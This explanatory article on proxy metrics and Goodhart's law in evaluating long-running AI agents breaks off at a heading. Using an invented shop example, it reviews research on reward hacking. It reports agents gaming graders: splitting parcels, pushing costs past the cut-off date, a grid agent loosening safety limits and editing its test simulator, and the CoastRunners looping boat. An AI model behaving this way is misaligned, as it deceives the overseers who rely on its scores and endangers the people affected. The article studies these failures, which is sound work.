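# Proxy metrics in the evaluation of long-running AI agents

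## What a proxy is, and why long tasks depend on proxies

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model connected to software tools, that works on a task by repeatedly acting and reading the result. A long-horizon agent takes many dependent actions, so its early choices affect much later results. It may spend days or months working on a codebase or running a small business. The outcome its evaluators care about often arrives late or takes a lot of work to establish, so they count something they can measure sooner or more easily, such as tasks completed, days survived or money held.

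The running example is an invented shop. Its owner has an AI agent manage it, which includes ordering stock, setting prices, answering customers and paying suppliers. The owner wants the business to be sound in five years. That is too long to wait to find out whether the agent is any good, so after six months the owner uses a small program to calculate a score out of 100 from the number of orders shipped, the days open and the cash held.

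The sound business in five years is the true objective, the long-term outcome that the people commissioning the work want. Orders, days and cash are proxies, measured quantities that the owner uses in place of the true objective. The program is the grader, which turns the agent's work into a score. A test suite, another AI model or a person could also be the grader. The six-month mark is the cut-off date, when the evaluation stops measuring even if the consequences continue.

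Suppose the score is 91 and the owner tells the bank that the agent runs the shop well. This is metric substitution, which means answering a question about the true objective with the value of a proxy, without saying so. The score itself may be sound. If the owner had instead said that the agent shipped 4,000 orders in six months and finished with £30,000, the claim would have been true and the bank could have drawn its own conclusions. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes the same mistake, called surrogation, among human managers who forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in for the goal and start to treat it as the goal.

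The grader can also introduce errors. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, separates the transcript of an agent's work from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the shop, checking the courier's records is better than reading the agent's monthly summary, though the records show only what had happened by the cut-off date. An AI model acting as grader may also reward fluent writing over results. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures this problem by the judge's false-pass rate, which is how often it passes failed work.

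### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with a goal once people use it as a target. It comes from monetary policy in the early 1970s, when central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target a monetary aggregate (one definition of the money supply). Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had been most steadily related to nominal incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.

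The economist Charles Goodhart, once Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when the authorities rely on it to control something. He explains the background in an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). Some weakening of such patterns was to be expected after the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74, but Goodhart found it remarkable that, in most countries, the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregate that the authorities had chosen as their target. The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies the conference paper as the first to mention the law by name, and Goodhart (1984) reprints it in *Problems of Monetary Management*. Goodhart describes the line as a humorous throwaway based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis behind it.

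The most familiar wording came later, from Marilyn Strathern, an anthropologist writing about audit in British universities. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Parker, Parsons and Azevedo point out in *Goodhart's Law* that the context was examination performance, and McIntyre (2000) notes that the restatement followed an essay by Keith Hoskin.

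Strathern's version is stronger than Goodhart's. Goodhart described a tendency, while Strathern claimed that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Goodhart's weaker form is safer for judging agents. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023), which looks for a common mechanism behind such failures in neuroscience, economics and ecology, notes that the measure often diverges only partially from the goal. An owner who dismisses cash as a measure because the agent aims at it has therefore overcorrected.

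### Four ways the link breaks

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In the paper's basic model, a regulator, like the shop's owner, cannot observe the goal and so accepts only states of the world in which a metric reaches some threshold. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which can occur in one shop.

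Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. In the simplest model, M equals G plus a random error, so anyone who selects for high M also selects for lucky errors. Suppose the owner tries forty agents in forty similar shops and keeps the one with the most cash. Part of its lead is skill and part is luck, such as a rival across the street closing. If skill and luck contribute equally to the spread between shops, and both follow a bell curve, about £5,000 of a £10,000 lead over the average comes from skill. The owner should expect only that £5,000 to recur. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the standard correction of shrinking each estimate towards the typical value. This removes the predictable overestimate, but it does not necessarily find a better agent, and it works only as well as the assumptions about the noise.

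Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to improve a goal by changing a proxy that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In the shop's trade, businesses that open more days a year might be healthier because steady demand gives them a reason to open. If the owner sees those figures and tells the agent to open on every public holiday, the shop will be open more days, but demand will stay the same.

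Extremal Goodhart concerns proxy values outside the range in which anyone has observed the proxy's relationship to the goal. Between £5,000 and £40,000, more cash makes a small shop safer because it covers a bad month. But a small shop with £150,000 in the bank probably got there by letting the shelves empty and putting off every repair. Demski and Garrabrant find this mechanism especially worrying because weak optimisation may not reveal it. Cash is a good guide until an agent becomes good enough at accumulating it.

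Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party whose goals differ from the regulator's. In all the records the owner studied, each customer's basket went out as one parcel, and the grader counts parcels as orders. An agent rewarded for orders can split each basket into five parcels. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, in which the agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that had been constant or unobserved. Parcel-splitting is also reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the work the task's designers intended.

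Demski and Garrabrant roughly order these effects by the level of optimisation at which they tend to appear, from lowest to highest: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. They offer no measurements for this, but if the ordering is even approximately right, testing a proxy on a weak agent gives poor evidence of how well it will grade a strong one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) said that its experiments could not capture adversarial effects because the models of the time were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that its results might not apply to models that could.

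### Three faults that look alike

People tend to say "Goodhart's law" whenever a score misleads, which lumps together faults that need different repairs.

A proxy may be poor from the start. If the lease requires every shop on a street to open daily, the number of days open can't distinguish sound shops from failing ones, even before an agent optimises it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) excludes such measures by requiring a proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving before anyone optimises the proxy. The paper's limiting case is the true reward with its sign reversed. Maximising it would do great harm, but nobody would call that reward hacking, because it was never a reasonable proxy.

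A proxy can also start out good and break under optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training, selection or the agent's own search pushes the proxy upward. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a traffic simulator where a few automated cars move among human drivers. The true objective is low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes when the cars follow a model of human driving. When the researchers trained the cars on speed alone, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the human-like driving the cars had started with. The number of orders shipped would fail in the same way if it tracked the health of shops run by people but stopped doing so once an agent learned to split parcels.

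The remaining fault is that a proxy can be sound until the cut-off date and wrong afterwards, even without manipulation or a bad choice of measure. In its second month the agent buys a cheap batch of kettles, sells them honestly and banks the money. Cash at six months is accurate and reflects the state of the shop as well as it ever did, but in the ninth month the kettles begin to fail and the refunds come in. Manheim, who lists this problem separately from the better-known ones, says that some outcomes fall outside any time frame the evaluator can capture, and that nobody knows how the intermediate results relate to them.

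The owner can tell these faults apart, at least in principle. Old records from shops that people ran can be checked to see whether cash ever tracked soundness. If it did, and no longer does in shops that agents run, pressure is the likely cause. Detecting a cut-off fault takes longer, because the only direct check is to keep measuring after the score is recorded. Pressure and a badly placed cut-off can also combine, because an agent that can work out when measurement ends can raise its score by pushing costs past that date.

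### Where the pressure comes from

Most AI models are trained on a proxy long before anyone uses them. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) observe in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that deep learning by definition makes a measure the target, since training adjusts the model's parameters to improve a number. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that the trained system does not fully satisfy its training objective, and that this objective is at best a proxy for what the developers wanted. If the shop's agent was trained in thousands of simulated shops that rewarded cash, it starts the job with habits that raise cash, regardless of what the owner says about the next five years.

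Choosing among models or runs puts pressure on a proxy even when no agent has changed. The owner's forty trials are an example, and so is a developer who runs one agent several times and publishes the best attempt. Anthropic's guide gives an example of the opposite policy, which requires every attempt to succeed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed on all of three attempts only about 42% of the time. The same agent has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and a reader who sees only that figure may mistake it for reliability.

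Pressure can also come from the agent's own search during the task. A capable agent compares plans, tries things and keeps what works, and if it knows or can guess how the grader operates, it plans around the grader too, even without malice. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large and rich enough set of strategies will inevitably contain some adversarial ones, so a sufficiently powerful search for high scores may find them. The search can also find good solutions that the grader doesn't recognize. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking problem in a test of customer-service agents, found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution, but the grader marked it as a failure.

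For this reason, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats reward hacking as a problem with the evaluator, regardless of the agent's intentions. That seems right for measurement, even if intentions matter for blame. An owner who counts parcels has a problem with any agent that can split a basket into several parcels, and an honest agent may inflate the count by accident while trying to speed up deliveries. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from optimizing harder for a proxy depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount.

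### What length adds

The problems described so far can occur in a task that takes an hour, but long tasks make them worse, first because of delay. Oliver Braganza, in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022), points out that a proxy used to decide an ongoing competition cannot contain information about later outcomes, because that information does not exist yet. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but they cannot. The owner choosing between two agents this year likewise cannot know how each agent's work will turn out later.

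Evaluators then focus on what they can measure early and neglect the rest. Thomas and Uminsky describe how the American bank Wells Fargo used cross-selling, the sale of more products to existing customers, to measure long-term customer relationships. Under intense pressure to raise the figure, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without customers' consent. Cross-selling had been a plausible sign of a lasting relationship, but the bank damaged its relationships with customers by pursuing it.

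Errors also compound. An agent that misreads a supplier's terms in week two will use them to set prices in week three, then order stock based on those prices in week four. Suppose, generously, that each day carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that eventually ruins the business. Then about 83% of shops will have avoided such a mistake after six months, and about 16% after five years. Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a six-month record can look excellent at an error rate that would ruin most shops before the owner's real deadline.

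Running many shops to the end would measure the success rate directly, but complete runs are scarce. If ten shops last the full five years and seven turn out sound, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate is about 35% to 93%, and the agent under test is by then five years old. Expert human judgement could fill part of the gap. Anthropic's guide calls it the gold standard for grading but lists its drawbacks as cost and slowness, both of which grow with the length of the work. A figure such as the 50% time horizon doesn't avoid the shortage either, because estimating it requires many attempts at tasks with known results. This figure is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent is estimated to complete half the time.

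Statisticians call an early or easily obtained measurement a surrogate when it is used to predict how a change will affect a later outcome. Six-month cash might be a good surrogate for deciding whether to replace the shop's agent. To find out, the owner would need both the six-month figures and the five-year results from a set of past replacements, and long tasks are slow to produce such records.

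## Theory: when raising a proxy stops helping

Most of the mathematics on proxies starts from the model behind regressional Goodhart, M = G + error. For the shop, the proxy M is the six-month score and the true objective G is soundness in five years. The error is whatever makes them differ, such as luck, a fault in the grader or a cost that arrives after the cut-off date. All three use the same scale, where an average shop has G = 0 and one unit is one standard deviation of G, roughly the typical distance between a shop and the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this model to work out how G changes as someone selects increasingly high values of M. The result depends on how often very large errors occur and whether they fall on good shops or bad ones.

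### Errors that follow a bell curve

Suppose G and the error are independent, so that knowing how sound a shop is gives no clue to its error. Suppose also that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. As with the cash lead among the forty agents, the best estimate is that half of a shop's lead over the average is real, so a score of 4 predicts G = 2. In general,

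expected G at score m = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)),

which here is m/2. A high score exaggerates, but a higher one always predicts a sounder shop.

The correlation between score and soundness still weakens at the top. It is 0.71 across all shops but only about 0.30 among the 1% with the highest scores, because their scores are close together while their soundness still varies a lot. Those shops average about 1.9 in soundness, which is excellent. The owner could use such a score to find good shops, but shouldn't rely on it much to rank the top ones.

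### A few very large errors

The next case is the same except for a rare fault. In one shop in a thousand, the grader counts some payments several times, and its error there is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 20.

| Score | Expected G, bell-curve errors only | Expected G, with the rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

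Without the fault, a shop must be both exceptionally good and exceptionally lucky to score 7, and fewer than one in two million does. The fault is far more common than that, so nearly every shop that scores 7 has it, and shops with the fault are on average no better than others. The owner would have trouble predicting this, because the fault lowers the overall correlation only from 0.71 to 0.68 and there is a 96% chance that none of the forty trial shops has it.

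An error has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. (The faulty grader's errors stop at 20, so strictly they have no heavy tail, but over these scores they behave as if they did.) *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for when G and the error are independent. If the error has a heavy tail (by a slightly stricter definition) and G's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average G of everyone above a threshold falls back to the population average as the threshold rises. If instead the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and G has no upper limit, this average grows without bound.

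Whether raising a proxy keeps helping depends on whether the true goal G or the proxy's error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both follow power laws and G has the heavier tail, the correlation between the proxy and G among top scorers approaches 1. For example, in a trade where a few businesses do enormously well, an extreme score probably belongs to one of them.

The same paper gives a rule of thumb for how selective to be. With a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume that G has a fixed maximum and the error follows a power law. In one example where both G and the error follow power laws, and the error has the heavier tail, the harm appears only when selecting about one candidate in four million. A safe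 cut-off therefore depends on the tails as well as the correlation, and learning the tails takes a great many completed evaluations.

### Benign, weak and strong effects

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible outcomes by what happens to G as the threshold on M rises:

- In a benign effect, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers goes to zero, but G still rises to its maximum. Bell-curve errors produce this.
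- In a weak effect, the average G stays below some ceiling short of its maximum, so further selection stops paying.
- In a strong effect, the average G falls to its minimum, so selection ends up choosing the worst shops.

If the correlation stays positive and G goes to its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. In 2024, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for a milder effect, a negative correlation among the top scorers. With the faulty grader, a higher score between 5 and 7 predicts a less sound shop, so the effect is strong by their definition. But it is weak by the 2025 definition, because the top scorers end up average rather than terrible.

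### When the error depends on the goal

Most of these theorems rely on the error being independent of G, which is a poor assumption for an agent at work. Time spent splitting parcels leaves the agent less time for suppliers, so a large error and a low G tend to occur together.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption in two cases. In the first, G and the error still follow bell curves but have covariance c, which is positive if they rise together and negative if one falls as the other rises. If G has variance a and the error has variance b, expected G changes by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each additional point of score. This rate is positive if G varies more than the error does, but otherwise it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, an agent that scores 4 has an expected G of −1, so the owner would do better to hire an agent with an average score.

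In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and its largest values occur mostly where G is lowest. This produces a strong effect, in which G falls towards its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected G to a quarter in one version, and to an eighth in another with a lighter tail. The usual advice to worry about heavy tails therefore applies only when errors are independent of the goal.

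Errors can cause trouble even when they are unbiased and thin-tailed. Kwa and colleagues imagine a grader that is noisy for cases within one standard deviation of average but exact for those further out. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling shops with lucky errors, because these shops far outnumber exceptional ones. However high the owner sets the bar, the average soundness of the shops that clear it cannot exceed the overall average by more than about one standard deviation.

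Agents also change the world that the score measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The test used to score candidate algorithms underestimated this drift, but its results still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true value. The best of 100,000 candidates had a true value of 56,539, while the one with the highest test result had a true value of 986. The simulation is a toy model, and the paper presents it only as suggestive, but a shop agent creates the same kind of loop when it discounts heavily and its customers learn to wait for sales.

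Developers often try to contain these problems by penalising an agent during training for moving far from the model they started with. They usually measure the distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each action. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails when the score has a heavy tail under the original model. Suppose the new agent behaves like the old one except that, with probability 1 in t, it scores t points higher. Its average score rises by about 1 whatever t is, but the penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows. The proof doesn't assume independence, but it shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

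Putting an upper limit on the score prevents the problem, but the limit can cause other harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose real returns are heavy-tailed. If the developer caps its reward, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Reporting the best of many runs

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best-measured of K candidates exaggerates:

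exaggeration = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured results, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. A further term drops out if the selection uses fresh test items. For forty different agents, with G and error as in the first example, the winner leads the average by about 3.1, and half of that lead is real. If one agent runs forty times, there are no real differences between the runs, so h² is 0 and the best run's lead is entirely luck.

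*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests this on two systems with identical true performance, selecting the best result from more variants of one than of the other. For the system with more variants, reporting the best of 3 inflates the score by 1.5 percentage points, and reporting the best of 50 inflates it by 4.0 points. The inflation grows by a factor of about 2.7, as κ does between 3 and 50 draws. The probability that this system wins the comparison rises from 48%, about chance, to 94%.

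Public rankings have the same problem on a smaller scale. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that selection inflated one leading score by 0.9 percentage points and lowers it to 78.3%. An error of that size can matter because new records often beat old ones by small margins. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rose 13 times in 2025.

A long-running agent that edits its own instructions may keep any change that raises its score. Suppose a change lowers performance by an amount e, and the measurement noise is normally distributed with standard deviation e. The agent will usually reject such a change, but when it accepts one, the measurement is too high by about 1.53e on average, so the loss of e looks like a gain of about 0.5e.

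Choosing the winner on one set of tests and reporting its score on another corrects for luck. This works only for errors that change from one set to the next, as luck does. A grader that counts each parcel as an order will make the same mistake on both sets, so an agent that has learned to split baskets into several parcels will win on both.

### Why true reward rises and then falls

So far G and the error have been random draws, which doesn't explain how an agent comes to trade one for the other. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its actions.

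In a small example, the shop's agent has up to ten hours of computing time a day to divide between maintenance and selling. Each hour of maintenance adds 3 to the true objective and 1 to the score, and each hour of selling adds 1 to the true objective and 2 to the score. Starting from zero hours of each, the agent raises the score fastest by adding two hours of selling for every hour of maintenance. This also raises the true objective, and when the ten hours run out, at 3.3 hours of maintenance and 6.7 of selling, both are 16.7. After that, the agent can raise the score only by moving hours from maintenance to selling. If it moves all of them, the score reaches 20 and the true objective drops to 10.

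Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy, meaning a complete rule for choosing actions, by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each situation. This makes each policy a point in a many-dimensional shape with flat faces and corners. A reward is a direction through this shape. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the shape raises both. Eventually the path hits a face and has to turn along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each later face. A smaller angle between the two rewards makes a decline less likely, but in the shop example the true reward fell even with an angle of 45 degrees.

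The experiments used small artificial worlds, including grids, random networks of up to 512 situations, and trees. The researchers drew pairs of reward functions at random, blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. Of 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a rise in true reward followed by a drop. The paper's introduction uses the phrase "high probability", which overstates a rate below one in five. The figure also doesn't carry over to real evaluations, where rewards aren't drawn at random and agents have far more ways to get a high score. The paper reports that the problem is milder in agents trained to prioritise immediate reward, which suggests it could be worse in work that lasts months.

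The geometry gives a stopping rule. If the developer can establish that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the rule is to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in the agent's behaviour drops below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the shop example, the proxy gains about 2.2 per unit before the turn and 0.7 after it. With θ at 45 degrees, the threshold is about 1.6, so the owner stops at the turn, which is the best point on the path. An owner who wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees would get a threshold of about 0.4 and continue past the turn to the bad end of the path.

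In the experiments, this rule prevented the drop every time, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule is conservative by design, because it stops optimization as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could start to fall, even if the actual true reward would have kept rising. It also can't correct the direction of optimization, as in the shop example, where it stops at 16.7 although ten hours of maintenance would have given 30.

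The proof relies on the bound θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from a measure of the true reward that is hard to obtain, such as expert judgement. This is reasonable when an expert can assess the task the same day. For the shop, that measure won't be available for five years, so until then the owner can only guess θ.

### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a kind of proxy that would need no stopping rule. A proxy is unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Ties don't count against it.

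Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans or doesn't clean each room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Counting the rooms equally when they differ in value can also be harmless. It never reverses a ranking if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but it does if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two together.

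These successes disappear once the robot may act at random. With the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen, and the bedroom nine times in ten, scores lower on the proxy (0.9) but higher on the true reward (1.9). Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can vary its probabilities freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. The reason is again geometric. If two directions differ, some small step goes forward in one and backward in the other, and an agent with room to move in every direction can take that step. Considering only policies that already score well doesn't help, since there is room to move among those too.

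The theorem does not hold for a finite list of policies, for which there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. An owner comparing forty finished agents has a finite list, but a developer training an agent on the score does not, so the same score may be fit for comparing agents but unfit for training them. The result guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, however, and the owner's mixture of orders, days and cash may not be one.

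The definition is too demanding for practical use. Laidlaw and colleagues call it "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it arguably too strict. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no training process would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals below some size, or weighting them by how likely the agent is to encounter them. Almost every real score is hackable by this definition, so knowing that a score is hackable gives its owner hardly any information about how badly it will fail.

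### What a finite evaluation leaves out

In work on employment contracts, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI agents. In its model, the quality of the work has N dimensions and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the dimensions, guided by a mixture of the owner's values and the grader's rewards. Wang and Huang call the grader's share of this mixture, λ, the alignment gap. They prove that for any λ between 0 and 1, the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation omits, and the owner ends up worse off than under the ideal division of effort.

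The theorem gives the direction of the distortion, but the size depends on the numbers. In the ten-hour example, now suppose maintenance and selling matter equally to the owner, the benefit of each grows with the square root of the time spent on it, and the grader rewards only selling. The ideal division is five hours each. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends eight hours selling and two on maintenance. Compared with the ideal, maintenance time falls by 60%, but the total benefit falls by only about 5%. If λ is 0.9, maintenance gets about six minutes and the total benefit is 23% below the ideal.

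The assumption that an evaluation omits something is safe, since real ones nearly always do. The assumption that effort on one dimension does nothing for the others is less obvious. An agent that keeps careful stock records to ship orders on time also makes the accounts more reliable, even if nobody grades the accounts. Wang and Huang accept that such overlap reduces the distortion, but argue that some remains unless the overlap is perfect.

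In their second result, each tool adds a dimension of quality (whether the agent uses it correctly), and each pair of tools that interact adds another (whether the output of one suits the other). If every pair interacts, 5 tools give 15 dimensions and 20 tools give 210. Two checks per tool cover 67% of the dimensions with 5 tools and 19% with 20. Coverage approaches zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of that number.

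This result assumes that a constant fraction of all pairs of tools interact, however many tools there are. That seems too high for the shop, where the tool that books couriers has little to do with the one that files tax returns. The result also counts all dimensions equally, though many of the 81% that nobody checks may hardly matter.

A single judgement of the whole job could cover all the interactions at once, provided it responds to everything the owner cares about. Wang and Huang object that a single number loses the most information because it is only one dimension of feedback. This objection fails within their own model, where the owner's total benefit is also a single number and an agent rewarded for it would have no distortion. On long tasks, however, a score that complete arrives too late.

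Wang and Huang also conjecture that, above some level of capability, agents will begin to spend effort to make their work harder to evaluate. They offer a partial argument, which they say is not a proof.

### The case for mild optimisation

None of this means that people should avoid imperfect proxies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that shows both the benefit and the danger. A model can produce three outputs, with these properties:

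| Output | How often the model produces it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy correctly ranks A above B, but gives the highest score to C, the worst of the three. Without any selection, average quality is 0.74. If an evaluator draws four outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, average quality rises to 0.84, because A usually beats B and C is rarely drawn. With twenty draws, C appears in a third of the sets and average quality falls to 0.73. With a hundred, it falls to 0.47. An evaluator who tested this same proxy with four draws would have had good reason to recommend it.

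Proxy errors also differ in their effect on training, and some of them help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies them by this effect. The familiar harmful kind scores a bad output above the best one. The paper adds a less obvious harmful kind, in which a bad output scores below the best output but above the agent's current average. Training can then stall near the bad output, which slows improvement even though the proxy still scores the best output highest.

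Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a general version of the case for restraint, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their baseline is the best an agent can do with no knowledge of its environment or of what the designer wants. They show that even if proxies can carry only a tiny amount of information about the true objective, at least one will beat this baseline when optimised with the right amount of pressure. The result requires only that, among the best uninformed policies, some have a chance of turning out better than others. The theorem shows that a good level of pressure exists but doesn't identify it.

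The same paper argues that a sufficiently capable agent will produce catastrophic results when it optimizes almost any fixed score that depends only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A weak agent can't do much about these shutdowns and would struggle to get a code change accepted. A very capable agent loosens the limits so that the shutdowns stop, and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The agent then gets an excellent score while the grid is at risk of a serious blackout.

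Under the theorem behind this, the minimum information a safe score needs is a multiple of 1/p, where p is the highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one specific outcome. In a complicated world p is tiny, so the minimum can be huge, but its size depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If p is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, and pursuing an arbitrary goal is worth about 0.01, the formula gives 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes. Developers collect far more human feedback than that. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by supposing that a single safe outcome might take terabytes to describe, and that a score would need to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

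The main version of the theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But real outcomes resemble each other, so someone who knows that bankruptcy is bad for one shop also knows that it is bad for the shop on the next street. A second version allows groups of outcomes with equal value, and the authors argue that the requirement probably stays large. Their argument is plausible for an agent that can reach situations unlike anything its designers considered, but weaker for a shop agent that can only order stock, set prices and send messages.

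*Take Goodhart Seriously* draws the most pessimistic conclusion from these results. It argues that a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, since the conditions for a benign one are narrow, and that developers need to limit optimisation because they cannot find the turning point in advance. The argument for a limit is better supported than the claim about the default. The theorems show that G can collapse under some combinations of tails and dependence, but not how common those combinations are. To find the turning point for a particular proxy, someone has to measure the true objective at several levels of optimisation pressure, using agents about as capable as those that will do the work.

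## Theory: partial credit and the date when measurement stops

Most attempts at a hard, long task fail. An agent that must get twenty steps right in a row, and gets each one right 80% of the time, completes the task in about 1.2% of attempts. A grader that records only success or failure gives nearly every run a zero, whether the agent went wrong at step two or step nineteen. So evaluators often give partial credit, which is points for reaching milestones along the way.

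Partial credit can recover a lot of the information that pass-or-fail grading discards. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 17 models on 46 tasks, such as repairing a climate-data pipeline or reproducing a published experiment, with a time limit of 90 minutes. 6.4% of runs earned at least 95% of the credit, which counted as a pass. Another 62.8% earned between 5% and 95%, and pass-or-fail grading would have scored them the same as runs that achieved nothing. Ten of the models never earned full credit on any task, so a pass rate that required full credit would have been zero for all ten.

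But milestones also give an agent more ways to score, and some of these can pay better than finishing.

### Two agents that went in circles

CoastRunners is a video game in which players race boats and earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company put the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that points would reflect finishing the race. An agent trained on the points found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats, and averaged 20% more points than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent towards a goal, but by OpenAI's account they were the game's own score.

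Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had encountered the problem much earlier, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal, and at first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the rest.

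Language models can fall into similar loops without any training on the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put several models on a small grid with a circular boat course and didn't tell them the goal. GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping onto a reward tile and straight back off it, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Looping was a poor strategy even by the visible reward, which averaged 9.4 for GPT-5-mini and 24.1 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. GPT-5-mini was stuck in its loop, unlike the CoastRunners agent, which scored more by looping than it would have by finishing.

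### When a loop beats the finish

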